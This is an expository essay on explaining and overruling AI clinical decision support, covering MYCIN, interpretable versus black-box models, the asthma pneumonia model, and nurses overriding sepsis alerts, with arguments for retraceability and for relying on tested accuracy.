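# Explaining and overruling AI decisions in medicine, and the limits of clinicians' accounts of their own judgement

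## What it means to retrace and overrule a machine's clinical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, an estimate of risk or a suggested treatment. Researchers have built such software since the early 1970s, and hospitals now use it to warn of sepsis, read scans and search records. A clinician may want to retrace the advice, which means establishing afterwards how the software got from the patient's data to its output. The clinician may also want to overrule the advice, which means acting against it. Researchers disagree about how far the ability to overrule depends on the ability to retrace. They also disagree about whether doctors, who often cannot fully explain their own decisions, can fairly demand a full explanation from a machine.

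Suppose a 76-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Her temperature is 37.9 °C, her white cell count is slightly high, and her chest X-ray shows a shadow at the base of the right lung. The hospital's system displays "pneumonia, 81%" and recommends antibiotics and intravenous fluid. The doctor examines her, notices swollen ankles, learns that she had a heart attack two years ago, and suspects heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs. Both illnesses cause breathlessness and can cloud an X-ray, but their treatments conflict. Doctors usually treat heart failure with a drug that removes fluid, and extra fluid can make it worse, but pneumonia can kill if it is not treated with antibiotics.

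The doctor might ask whether the machine processed today's X-ray or an old one, whether anyone entered the ankle findings, how much of the 81% comes from the shadow, and why these findings would point to infection rather than heart failure. She might also ask how often the system has been right about patients like this one, which she could learn from its track record without retracing the decision.

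Overruling the system requires action as well as disbelief. The clinician has to withhold the treatment it recommended, order what she thinks is right, and perhaps record a reason, all within the hospital's rules about who may depart from the advice. She can also overrule it in part, for example by starting the antibiotics, withholding the fluid, and ordering a blood test for strain on the heart.

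### From printed rules to chatbots

How much she could learn by asking depends on the kind of system. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections such as meningitis and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of about 600 if-then rules drawn from experts. Under one rule, if the organism is gram-negative (a staining result) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1) that it is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could achieve it and the facts those rules required, asking the physician for facts along the way.

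In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how a physician could retrace the program's reasoning. The program kept a "history tree" of each consultation. Each node was a goal, stored with the rules tried and the reason any rule had failed. Typing WHY moved up the tree and typing HOW moved down it. In their worked example, the program's question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A physician who types WHY gets a rule in English: the organism is a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, so if the infection began outside the hospital, there is strong evidence for the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up the next rule, which depends on the organism's family. Typing HOW about the gram stain returns "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

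According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the MYCIN project, explanation was not part of the original plan, and Shortliffe first added a command to display the current rule because it helped with debugging. In 1973 G. Anthony Gorry, whose group at MIT had written a program to advise on acute kidney failure, argued that such a program must give its reasons in terms a physician can understand, so that the expert can find and correct a wrong step. The MYCIN group adopted this goal. Nearly ten years later they surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The retrospective adds that, whatever physicians prefer, they have to understand a program's advice because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do on the basis of it.

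In a test at Stanford, eight specialists in infectious disease judged prescriptions for ten patients and rated 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the faculty. Despite these results and its good explanations, MYCIN never entered routine care. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, suggest that this was because it was separate from other hospital systems and its rules took so much effort to maintain.

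Statistical risk scores take their numbers from the records of past patients instead of from experts' rules. In a common form, logistic regression, the software multiplies each finding $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

If the system in the pneumonia case worked like this, fever might add 0.9 to the sum and swollen ankles subtract 0.7, and the doctor could read both figures off a printed table. Many alerts in use give doctors much less information. Sepsis warnings also have a mixed record. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* quotes a co-author of a study of one such system, TREWS, who concedes that most earlier systems were wrong much more often than right. When a clinician confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours,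 the patient's first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner than for other patients with an alert, after adjustment for severity. With some devices, staff don't even know what to look for. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a chest sensor at UC Davis Health that flagged changes in vital signs without specifics. The hospital dropped it after piloting it for about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

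Neural networks for images drew attention to the problem of opacity. These networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, transforms it and passes on the result. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the right answer. By 2017, researchers had networks that classified skin cancers about as well as dermatologists, and others that detected diabetic eye disease. Anyone with access can inspect every weight, but nothing in the weights corresponds to a sentence such as "a shadow in one lung suggests infection", so there is no rule to print.

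The newest systems are large language models, which developers train on huge quantities of text and which answer in ordinary language. Stanford Medicine introduced one, ChatEHR, in 2025 so that clinicians could ask questions about a patient's record. Scientific American reports that one physician credited it with finding critical information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a diagnosis. A pilot in Utah goes further and uses chatbot technology to renew prescriptions, over the objections of physicians' associations. If a doctor asks a language model for its reasons, it generates them in the same way as it generated the answer. In the pneumonia case, its explanation would read far better than anything MYCIN printed, but the doctor would have much less assurance that it described how the 81% came about.

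### "Re-traceable on demand"

In the years before chatbots, neural networks prompted Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, to require that results be "re-traceable on demand". This demand is central to much of the debate, but it takes up only a few sentences of the paper, most of which is a research programme with sections on medical images, molecular data and text. The demand is also narrower than people sometimes suppose, since the paper expressly rejects both a ban on automatic learning and a duty to explain everything all the time. The paper lists the occasions on which someone might ask to retrace a result: general understanding, teaching, learning, research and, occasionally, a court case.

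The paper doesn't clearly distinguish reproducing a decision from understanding it. Its conclusion warns Europe against deploying systems whose unexpected decisions "cannot be reproduced", and also asks that humans be able to understand, re-enact and influence the process. An engineer who has stored the software and the patient's data can usually rerun an image network and get the same 81% without learning why. Understanding is much harder, and Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge this. After citing experiments in which tiny changes to an image fool a network, they write that none of this suggests easy interpretability is even possible.

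The other is a concession. Directly after the demand, Holzinger and colleagues add that people often assume humans can explain their decisions, but that this is often not the case, since experts are sometimes "not able, or even not willing" to do so. A critic can take this as an admission that medicine already relies on unexplained decisions and that the demand on machines is a double standard. A supporter can reply that unexplained human decisions are a poor reason to add unexplained machine ones. The 2017 text gives little support to either argument, because the remark is only two sentences long, has no citation, study or example behind it, and leads to no conclusion.

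The later papers differ slightly. In 2019 Holzinger and colleagues repeated the "on demand" wording almost exactly, but kept only the claim about inability and dropped the one about unwillingness. They attributed the inability to the vast and varied sources of information that experts draw on, but still cited no evidence. By December 2024, in the editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, Holzinger, Kurt Zatloukal and Heimo Müller allowed that complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts, though they thought well-chosen interventions could still preserve accountability and safety.

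### Three things that go by the name of explanation

Much of the disagreement about explaining comes from using one word for a record, an account of influence and a medical reason.

A record lists the inputs, such as the X-ray taken at 09:14 and the white cell count, along with the software version and the output. This is often enough. The doctor in the pneumonia case, for example, could discover from the record alone that the system had processed last spring's X-ray, or that nobody had entered anything about the patient's ankles.

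An account of influence identifies which inputs changed the output and, ideally, by how much. For example, the shadow might have raised the probability a great deal and the temperature only slightly. A medical reason connects those inputs to the disease. For instance, infection often settles in one part of one lung and causes fever, whereas fluid from a failing heart more often collects in both lungs.

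MYCIN shows how much the last two can differ. William Clancey tried to turn the program into a tutor for medical students and found that its explanations taught them surprisingly little. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* takes as its example a rule that forbids tetracycline for patients under eight. MYCIN could print that rule, but it could not add that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, because nobody had put that in. The order of its questions could have no medical reason at all. The program might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had typed in the alcoholism rule first. Clancey reports that physicians who follow such rules also "very often can't explain why the rules are correct", or produce reasons so slowly and tentatively that they are plainly not recalling steps they had taken.

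He also points out that a false reason can be useful. Generations of students used the explanation "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid signals bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited it, but it still works as a memory aid. In the 1970s, Clancey's group had thought of rule explanations in general as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Ten years after his original article, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead regarded them as rationales written after the event, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it right.

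Researchers call a model interpretable if it is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation, as with a short list of rules or a risk score with a few weights. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision by a separate method, such as a second program that colours the parts of an X-ray that influenced a network's decision. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Holzinger and colleagues propose training a second network to write explanations for the first, but concede that its reasons need not correlate with those the original network used. Faithfulness also differs from usefulness to a clinician, for which the 2019 paper coined the word "causability".

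People give post-hoc explanations too. For the 2019 paper, Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist what had been relevant to a diagnosis of alcoholic liver disease. He listed about a dozen findings, including ballooned cells, slight scarring and moderate fat. The researchers note that such features carry different weights in the diagnosis, but his list did not include the weights, and they did not check whether those findings had driven his judgement.

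### Overruling in both directions

The demand that Holzinger and colleagues made in 2017 is conditional on AI systems complementing medical professionals and "in some cases even" overruling them. Most writers use "overrule" or "override" to mean that the clinician rejects the machine's advice, so a writer who means that the machine overrules the clinician needs to say so. In 2019 Holzinger and colleagues softened the phrase and wrote of future systems that play a huge part in the decision.

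Software cannot treat a patient itself, so it can prevail over a clinician only through a protocol or a superior. Scientific American describes how a hospital's system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and it might end up in her lungs. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Hart could challenge the alert without knowing how the system had produced it, but he needed to know about the catheter and to have a physician nearby who could order a different treatment.

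Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a 2023 newspaper report, describes a sepsis alert that fired for a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis. She was sure the alert had not accounted for his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she needed a physician's approval to override it and risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The hospital disputes her reading of the rules. It says that its protocols are recommended, not required, that nurses face discipline only for something blatantly against standards of care, and that physicians and nurses have final authority. Both accounts may be sincere, but even if the rules let nurses override an alert, a nurse who believes they don't will behave much as if she were forbidden to.

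How common this is remains uncertain. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, also reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% could override the system, 31% could not and 34% needed permission. Those 31% are fewer than 80 nurses, and the union is not neutral because it is in dispute with hospitals over staffing and technology.

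European regulators have mostly focused on the clinician's power to intervene. EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines human oversight as including the ability to intervene, so a nurse who may only watch would not count as overseeing the system. A draft of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, required that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The European Parliament's version of the draft added that people should not interfere where this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance". Read strictly, that gives some grounds for letting a well-tested machine's decision stand.

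Under the same draft, overseers were to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants in a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, explained that accepting a suggestion is much easier than forming a well-founded objection to it. A Michigan nurse who trains others told the newspaper that younger colleagues often trust the algorithm over their own observations, though that is one trainer's impression. Automation bias differs from what happened to Beebe, who checked, disagreed and complied. The doctor in the pneumonia case shows automation bias if she orders the fluid because the screen recommends it and never looks at the ankles. If she looks, objects and orders it anyway because the protocol leaves her no choice, the machine's recommendation has overridden her judgement, and a better explanation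 on the screen would not have changed the treatment.

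## The case for being able to reconstruct a decision on demand

A clinician who is free to overrule a machine still has to judge when to do so. People who want reconstructable decisions argue that she can't judge well without knowing how the machine reached its answer, but they disagree about how much she needs to know. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would allow only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Holzinger would allow any model if an expert can retrace its decisions when asked. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who work on medical ethics, ask for less detail about the machine's inner workings but want patients to have enough information to dispute a diagnosis.

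### How much to require

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She mainly criticizes the usual remedy of building a second model to explain the first. The second model can't match the first in every case, because if it did, people could use it instead of the original. If the two models agree in nine cases out of ten, a doctor can't tell whether they agree about the patient in front of her.

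An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

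Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule doesn't require anyone to give up accuracy, but how strict it is depends on who has to prove what. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates it so that the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That is very hard to prove, and according to the same text, black boxes would probably pass rarely if ever. Rudin also offers a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

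Rudin can be strict because she thinks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth, at least for data in meaningful columns such as age and blood pressure. On records from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She has also never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though that is one researcher's experience. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, responds directly to Rudin that her rule is not an option because it would mean giving up the best-performing methods. His leading example is a network that classifies photographs of skin. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. Much of their disagreement is therefore about different kinds of data,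 and her rule is most persuasive for alerts based on vital signs and laboratory results.

Holzinger accepts post-hoc explanations, but he also wants the expert to be able to question the machine. She should be able to ask why it gave a result and, for example, what it would have concluded if the cells on a slide had been slightly bigger. The doctor in the pneumonia case could ask what the 81% would become if the temperature were normal.

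Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from the patient's right under European data protection law to contest an automated decision. They argue that this right is empty if the patient can only say "I disagree". They list thirteen pieces of information that would make it effective, under the headings of data, bias, performance and the division of labour. The woman with pneumonia, or her doctor on her behalf, could find out:

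- which of her data the system used and where they came from
- what data the developers trained it on, who labelled them, and whether anyone tested for bias
- how often the system is right, which findings mattered most, what the alternatives were, and what would lead to a new decision
- how much of the diagnosis was the machine's, how much was the doctor's, and who is responsible

The hospital would have to tell every patient when it had used AI advice, but would supply the rest of the information only if the patient contested that advice. Ploug and Holm would hold doctors to comparable requirements, to avoid a double standard. They also say that contestability does not reduce accuracy, because it requires so little transparency about the computation itself. That is true of most of the list, but the hospital would have to name the findings that mattered most, and with a neural network it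 could do this only through a post-hoc explanation, which Rudin distrusts.

### Catching errors

The best-known argument for understanding a medical model comes from a project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers still decided that the networks were too dangerous to use, for reasons given in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

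Another program in the comparison had learned if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent these patients home without the care that was keeping them alive.

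Nobody saw this rule inside the neural network. The researchers inferred that the network had learned the pattern too, since it was more accurate. They knew how to correct the asthma error, for instance by retraining the network without those patients, but they worried about other errors they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, they could correct that mistake by changing one weight.

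Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died, with a more flexible kind of interpretable model:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

For each finding $x_j$, a curve $f_j$ replaces the fixed weight of logistic regression, so the risk from age can stay low until about 50 and then rise. The terms $f_{ij}$ cover pairs of findings, such as age combined with cancer. The function $g$ links the total to a probability. The finished model had 56 terms, each of which a doctor could view as a graph. The model scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the interpretable model performed almost as well as they did.

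The asthma pattern appeared again, and an expert could remove it by deleting the term or redrawing the graph. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the researchers believe the old neural network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. They missed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program produced no rules about them.

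Testing on past patients would not have exposed any of this. Asthma patients in the records did survive more often, so a model that predicts this scores better. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the model is good for health insurers as it is, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The story supports Rudin better than it supports Holzinger. The researchers found the danger by reading a whole model before any patient depended on it. Retracing decisions on demand would have helped only if a doctor had become suspicious about a particular patient. She might well have been surprised by a low risk rating for an asthmatic, but she could easily have overlooked a history of chest pain. Opaque models can be checked too. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine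 and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She says that an interpretable model would have revealed this, but the researchers who built the network noticed it anyway.

Retracing a single decision is most useful when the doctor knows something that may not be in the database. If the 81% already reflects the swollen ankles, she would be wrong to count them again. If it doesn't, she should trust the figure less. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

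### Teaching, research and evidence in court

The argument that reconstructing decisions helps to teach medicine has little support. Holzinger and colleagues name medical education among the purposes of explainable AI, but they say that their paper deals only with the explanations physicians give each other, which they distinguish from those teachers give students. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) also lists education among the things a physician may want from an explanation, but does not show that anyone learns from one. There is reason to doubt it, because MYCIN could display every rule it used and still taught students little.

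Research gives a better reason. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s, the choice of algorithm changed performance on a fixed set of data by at most 1%. The large gains came when her team used interpretable models to find and correct errors and false assumptions in the data. In medicine, Holzinger describes a Toronto network that processed 840,000 small images of tissue and formed features that correlated with structures pathologists already recognise. He thinks finding such overlaps can help to remove bias. A model can also reveal a pattern worth investigating, as the chest pain graph did, but someone still has to find out whether earlier treatment is the cause.

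Nobody has worked out the argument from court evidence in much detail. Rudin comes closest, in a remark about criminal justice. She writes that if a program doesn't use race, an automated explanation that it predicts an arrest because the defendant is black would confuse the judge, the lawyers and the defendant. The same could happen in a dispute over a misdiagnosis. A stored record would show what the doctor saw on the screen, but a plausible but unfaithful account of why the program displayed it could do more harm in court than no account.

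### Informed consent

Before a patient agrees to treatment, a doctor is supposed to help her understand why she needs it. Khan and Ewuoso (2024) argue that a clinician cannot adequately share what she doesn't understand. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows a machine she can't understand and the patient then follows the doctor.

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm consider what patients would want to know, and expect most to ask nothing. Others might ask why the doctor thinks they have this disease, how good the AI is, why she followed its advice, or whether its developer has a conflict of interest. Current explanation methods answer few of these questions, because they mostly identify the findings that influenced the model's output. They are particularly poor at explaining why the diagnosis is one disease and not another.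 The woman in the emergency department, who had a heart attack two years ago, might reasonably ask why this isn't her heart again, and a coloured patch on an X-ray doesn't answer that. Ploug and Holm based their list of questions on their own reasoning, not a survey. If the list is roughly right, consent is a good reason for contestability but a weaker one for retracing the computation, because test results are what show how good the AI is.

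### Responsibility

Many official bodies want the physician to answer for a decision even when a machine helped her make it. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) argue in *Percentages and reasons* that if the machine is a black box, this puts her in a position she cannot rationally resolve.

They borrow philosophy's distinction between first-order and higher-order evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the question, as the swollen ankles do. Higher-order evidence is evidence that somebody else has evidence, such as a colleague's opinion that this is pneumonia. Two doctors who disagree can show each other their findings and argue. A black box resembles a colleague who refuses to give reasons, so the physician can only consider how often it has been right.

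According to Herrmann and colleagues, the clinician should follow the system if it is always right and keep to her own diagnosis if it is right less often than she is. If the two are equally good, she may also keep to her diagnosis after rechecking her findings. The difficulty arises when the system is better than she is but still makes mistakes, which they regard as the normal case.

In their example, the system is right 95% of the time and the physician 85%. If there are only two possible diagnoses and their mistakes are unrelated, they would disagree about 185 patients in every 1,000. The system would be right about 77% of those, which favours following it. But the physician also knows things that affect how likely she is to be right about a particular patient, such as whether she is tired, whether this is a textbook case, and whether she has noticed a smell or a skin colour that the system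 has no data on. If she is right 97% of the time in clear cases, the system would be right in only 37% of their disagreements about those cases, assuming it is still right 95% of the time. She can't tell whether it is, because AI systems sometimes fail on cases that people find easy. One image program identified a dragonfly as a manhole cover and put the probability at 99%.

The problem is real, but "cannot rationally resolve" seems too strong. The physician can still make a reasonable bet, and a better one if she knows how the system performs on patients like this one, even if nobody can explain this result. An explanation would also help if it showed that the system never received the ankle findings.

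Herrmann and colleagues think that explainable systems can make strange errors too, and that explanation is irrelevant to many medical uses of AI. They therefore do not conclude that explanations would solve her problem, and would rather reconsider whether she should bear the ultimate responsibility. Their dilemma supports the demand for reconstruction only if one insists that the responsibility must stay with her, which they do not. Clinicians seem to insist on it. Those interviewed for *Should Physicians Take the Rap?* (2025), by Lang, Kostick-Quenet and Smith, all held physicians responsible for using black-box tools, though the researchers doubt that this is morally adequate.

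### Causability and how to measure it

A doctor can retrace a decision and still not understand it, so Holzinger and colleagues separate explainability from causability. Explainability is technical and means identifying the parts of the data and the model that contributed to a result. Causability is how well an explanation helps a human expert understand causes in a particular setting. They judge it by whether the expert understands as much as the task requires, how much effort this takes, and how satisfied the expert is. They based this definition on the similar one engineers use for usability.

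They call explainability a property of the system, because a part of the model either contributed to the result or didn't, whoever is looking. Causability depends on a human model of how the disease works, so they call it a property of the person. A patch of colour at the base of the right lung might be enough for a radiologist but mean nothing to a first-year student. A colleague explaining a diagnosis already uses a model of the disease, but most machine learning systems contain only correlations, which someone has to connect with the causes a doctor knows about. Still, "property of the person" is imprecise, because by their own definition causability also depends on the explanation and the setting. Ploug and Holm more sensibly describe it as a relation between the expert and the system.

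To measure it, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, introduced the System Causability Scale. The user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They include "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality", and others on whether the data covered the known causal factors, whether the user could change the level of detail, whether the explanations were consistent, and whether they arrived in time. The score is the sum of the ratings $r_i$ divided by the maximum:

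$$\text{SCS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i$$

The score can therefore range from 0.2 to 1. For example, one doctor in Ottawa rated the Framingham tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary heart disease from age, sex, smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

Holzinger and colleagues concede that the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, which makes adding up the ratings questionable. More seriously, the scale records only what users believe about their own understanding. None of the ten statements tests whether the user has understood correctly or whether the explanation is faithful, so a fluent but false explanation could score a perfect 1. The Ottawa doctor gave the Framingham tool 5 out of 5 for helping to understand causality, although it is a statistical prediction model, presumably because the doctor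 already knew what smoking does to arteries.

### What clinicians ask for

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. The participants saw a prototype that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each patient, two methods listed the three main factors behind the warning, and the lists did not agree. In one case, one method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, and the other left it out.

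This bothered the clinicians less than one might expect. Several said that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Twelve of the fourteen would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Six said or implied that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if its explanation was "not that great", because the staff were responsible for finding out what was wrong.

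Six of the fourteen participants thought that the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. One nurse wanted little explanation for a bed allocation, but more for a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Only two raised seniority, and they thought that junior staff, who are still learning, need explanations more than senior staff do. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this difference in their discussion, and add that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians get used to it. That may be true, but none of the participants had used an AI-driven support tool at work, and the study didn't follow anyone over time.

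The clinicians were more definite about format. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, and seven wanted explanations to be short, simple and optional. Six wanted to know how certain the system was and whether it might be biased. In other interviews, reported in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, a clinician asked for the reasons behind the thresholds: "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?"

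All this fits an explanation on demand better than one that appears with every alert. But the Australian researchers chose only cases with correct predictions, so the interviews can't show what clinicians would want from an explanation of a wrong one. In the studies that *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* brings together, clinicians cared about explanations particularly when the machine's result differed from their own judgement, and were frustrated when they couldn't get one.

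## The case for relying on tested accuracy instead of explanation

Several philosophers and lawyers agree with the senior nurse who would take a warning seriously despite a poor explanation. They think hospitals should judge diagnostic software much as they judge drugs, by how well it does in tests, and worry less about how it reaches its answers. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for this view in 2019.

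### Medicine without mechanisms

London starts from the old idea that experts earn trust by explaining themselves. Structural engineers can do this because they understand loads and materials well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. London thinks doctors seldom understand the body that well. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work even when nobody knows why they work.
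2. Medicine's theories about causes are incomplete and often wrong, and doctors who relied on them have harmed patients.
3. Careful tests can show that a treatment or a diagnostic system is reliable without any theory of how it works.
4. Machine learning finds associations, which may not be causes, so a doctor who can read a model still doesn't learn what to change in the patient.
5. Choosing a less accurate system means more missed diagnoses and more unnecessary tests.

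London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, nobody should rank explanation above accuracy as a general rule. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that their benefits make up for their extra errors.

London's drug examples mostly hold up. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and in 1971 John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Doctors used it for about seventy years without knowing how it worked, somewhat less than the "nearly a century" London gives. Lithium is a better example. Psychiatrists have used it since 1949, and researchers know that it inhibits at least two enzymes in nerve cells, but they still haven't established which effect, if either, steadies mood. London could also have used paracetamol. Scientific American quotes a researcher who found that it reduces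 cannabinoid production in rodents and thinks it probably has several targets. He and another scientist suspect that nobody has much incentive to find out how it works because it works so well.

There is also good evidence that plausible theories mislead doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying than in the control group.

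One of London's examples is now out of date. In 2019 he cited years of failed Alzheimer's drugs based on the theory that plaques of a protein called amyloid help cause the disease. In a 2022 trial of about 1,800 people, lecanemab, which clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. The benefit was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, but the theory did lead to a drug that had an effect. London could fairly answer that it took a trial to show that the drug worked.

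A program's accuracy can change with a hospital's scanner, record system and patients, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same everywhere. London proposes approving each system for a specific decision, as regulators approve a drug for a specific illness. Developers would test it on data from several places, find where it becomes inaccurate, compare it with existing care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. This would take developers a lot of work, probably more than many explanation requirements would.

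London also disagrees with Caruana about the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. He thinks the model was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that a hospital could use it to find people who need more than the usual care. It would be a mistake to use it to decide who can go without care, because nobody had tested it for that purpose. He adds that treatment affects everyone's results, so correcting the asthma term wouldn't make the rest of the model a measure of untreated risk. This is a good point, and the odd results for chest pain support it. But somebody has to notice that the intended use differs from the tested one, and in the 1990s the researchers noticed because they could read a rule. A trial of sending low-risk patients home would probably have revealed the problem too, but only after some patients had been harmed.

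### Doubts about the explanations on offer

London mainly argues that doctors can do without explanations, while other critics think the available ones are too poor to help. In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called the idea that current methods can explain decisions about individual patients a "false hope". They discuss heat maps, which colour the influential parts of an image. Suppose the map in the pneumonia case is brightest at the base of the right lung. The doctor will probably assume that the network responded to the shadow, but that area also contains blood vessels and the edge of the heart, and the map doesn't show which of them mattered. She has to guess, and may well choose whatever she would have looked at herself. Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations are useful for checking how a model behaves overall,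 but for decisions about single patients they recommend thorough testing, including at hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

Heat maps are often bad at locating disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* compares heat maps made by seven methods with the marks that human experts drew on X-rays. All seven methods did significantly worse than the experts, and the best of them fell furthest behind on small findings and complicated shapes. A map that highlights the wrong area may still correctly show what the network used, so a doctor who sees a strange map can't tell whether the map or the network is wrong.

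Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, say that post-hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding", the impression that they understand a black box better than they do. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. After a mistake, an approximate explanation may mislead investigators, especially if the system consists of several black boxes that each need their own explanation. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake the associations in an explanation for causes.

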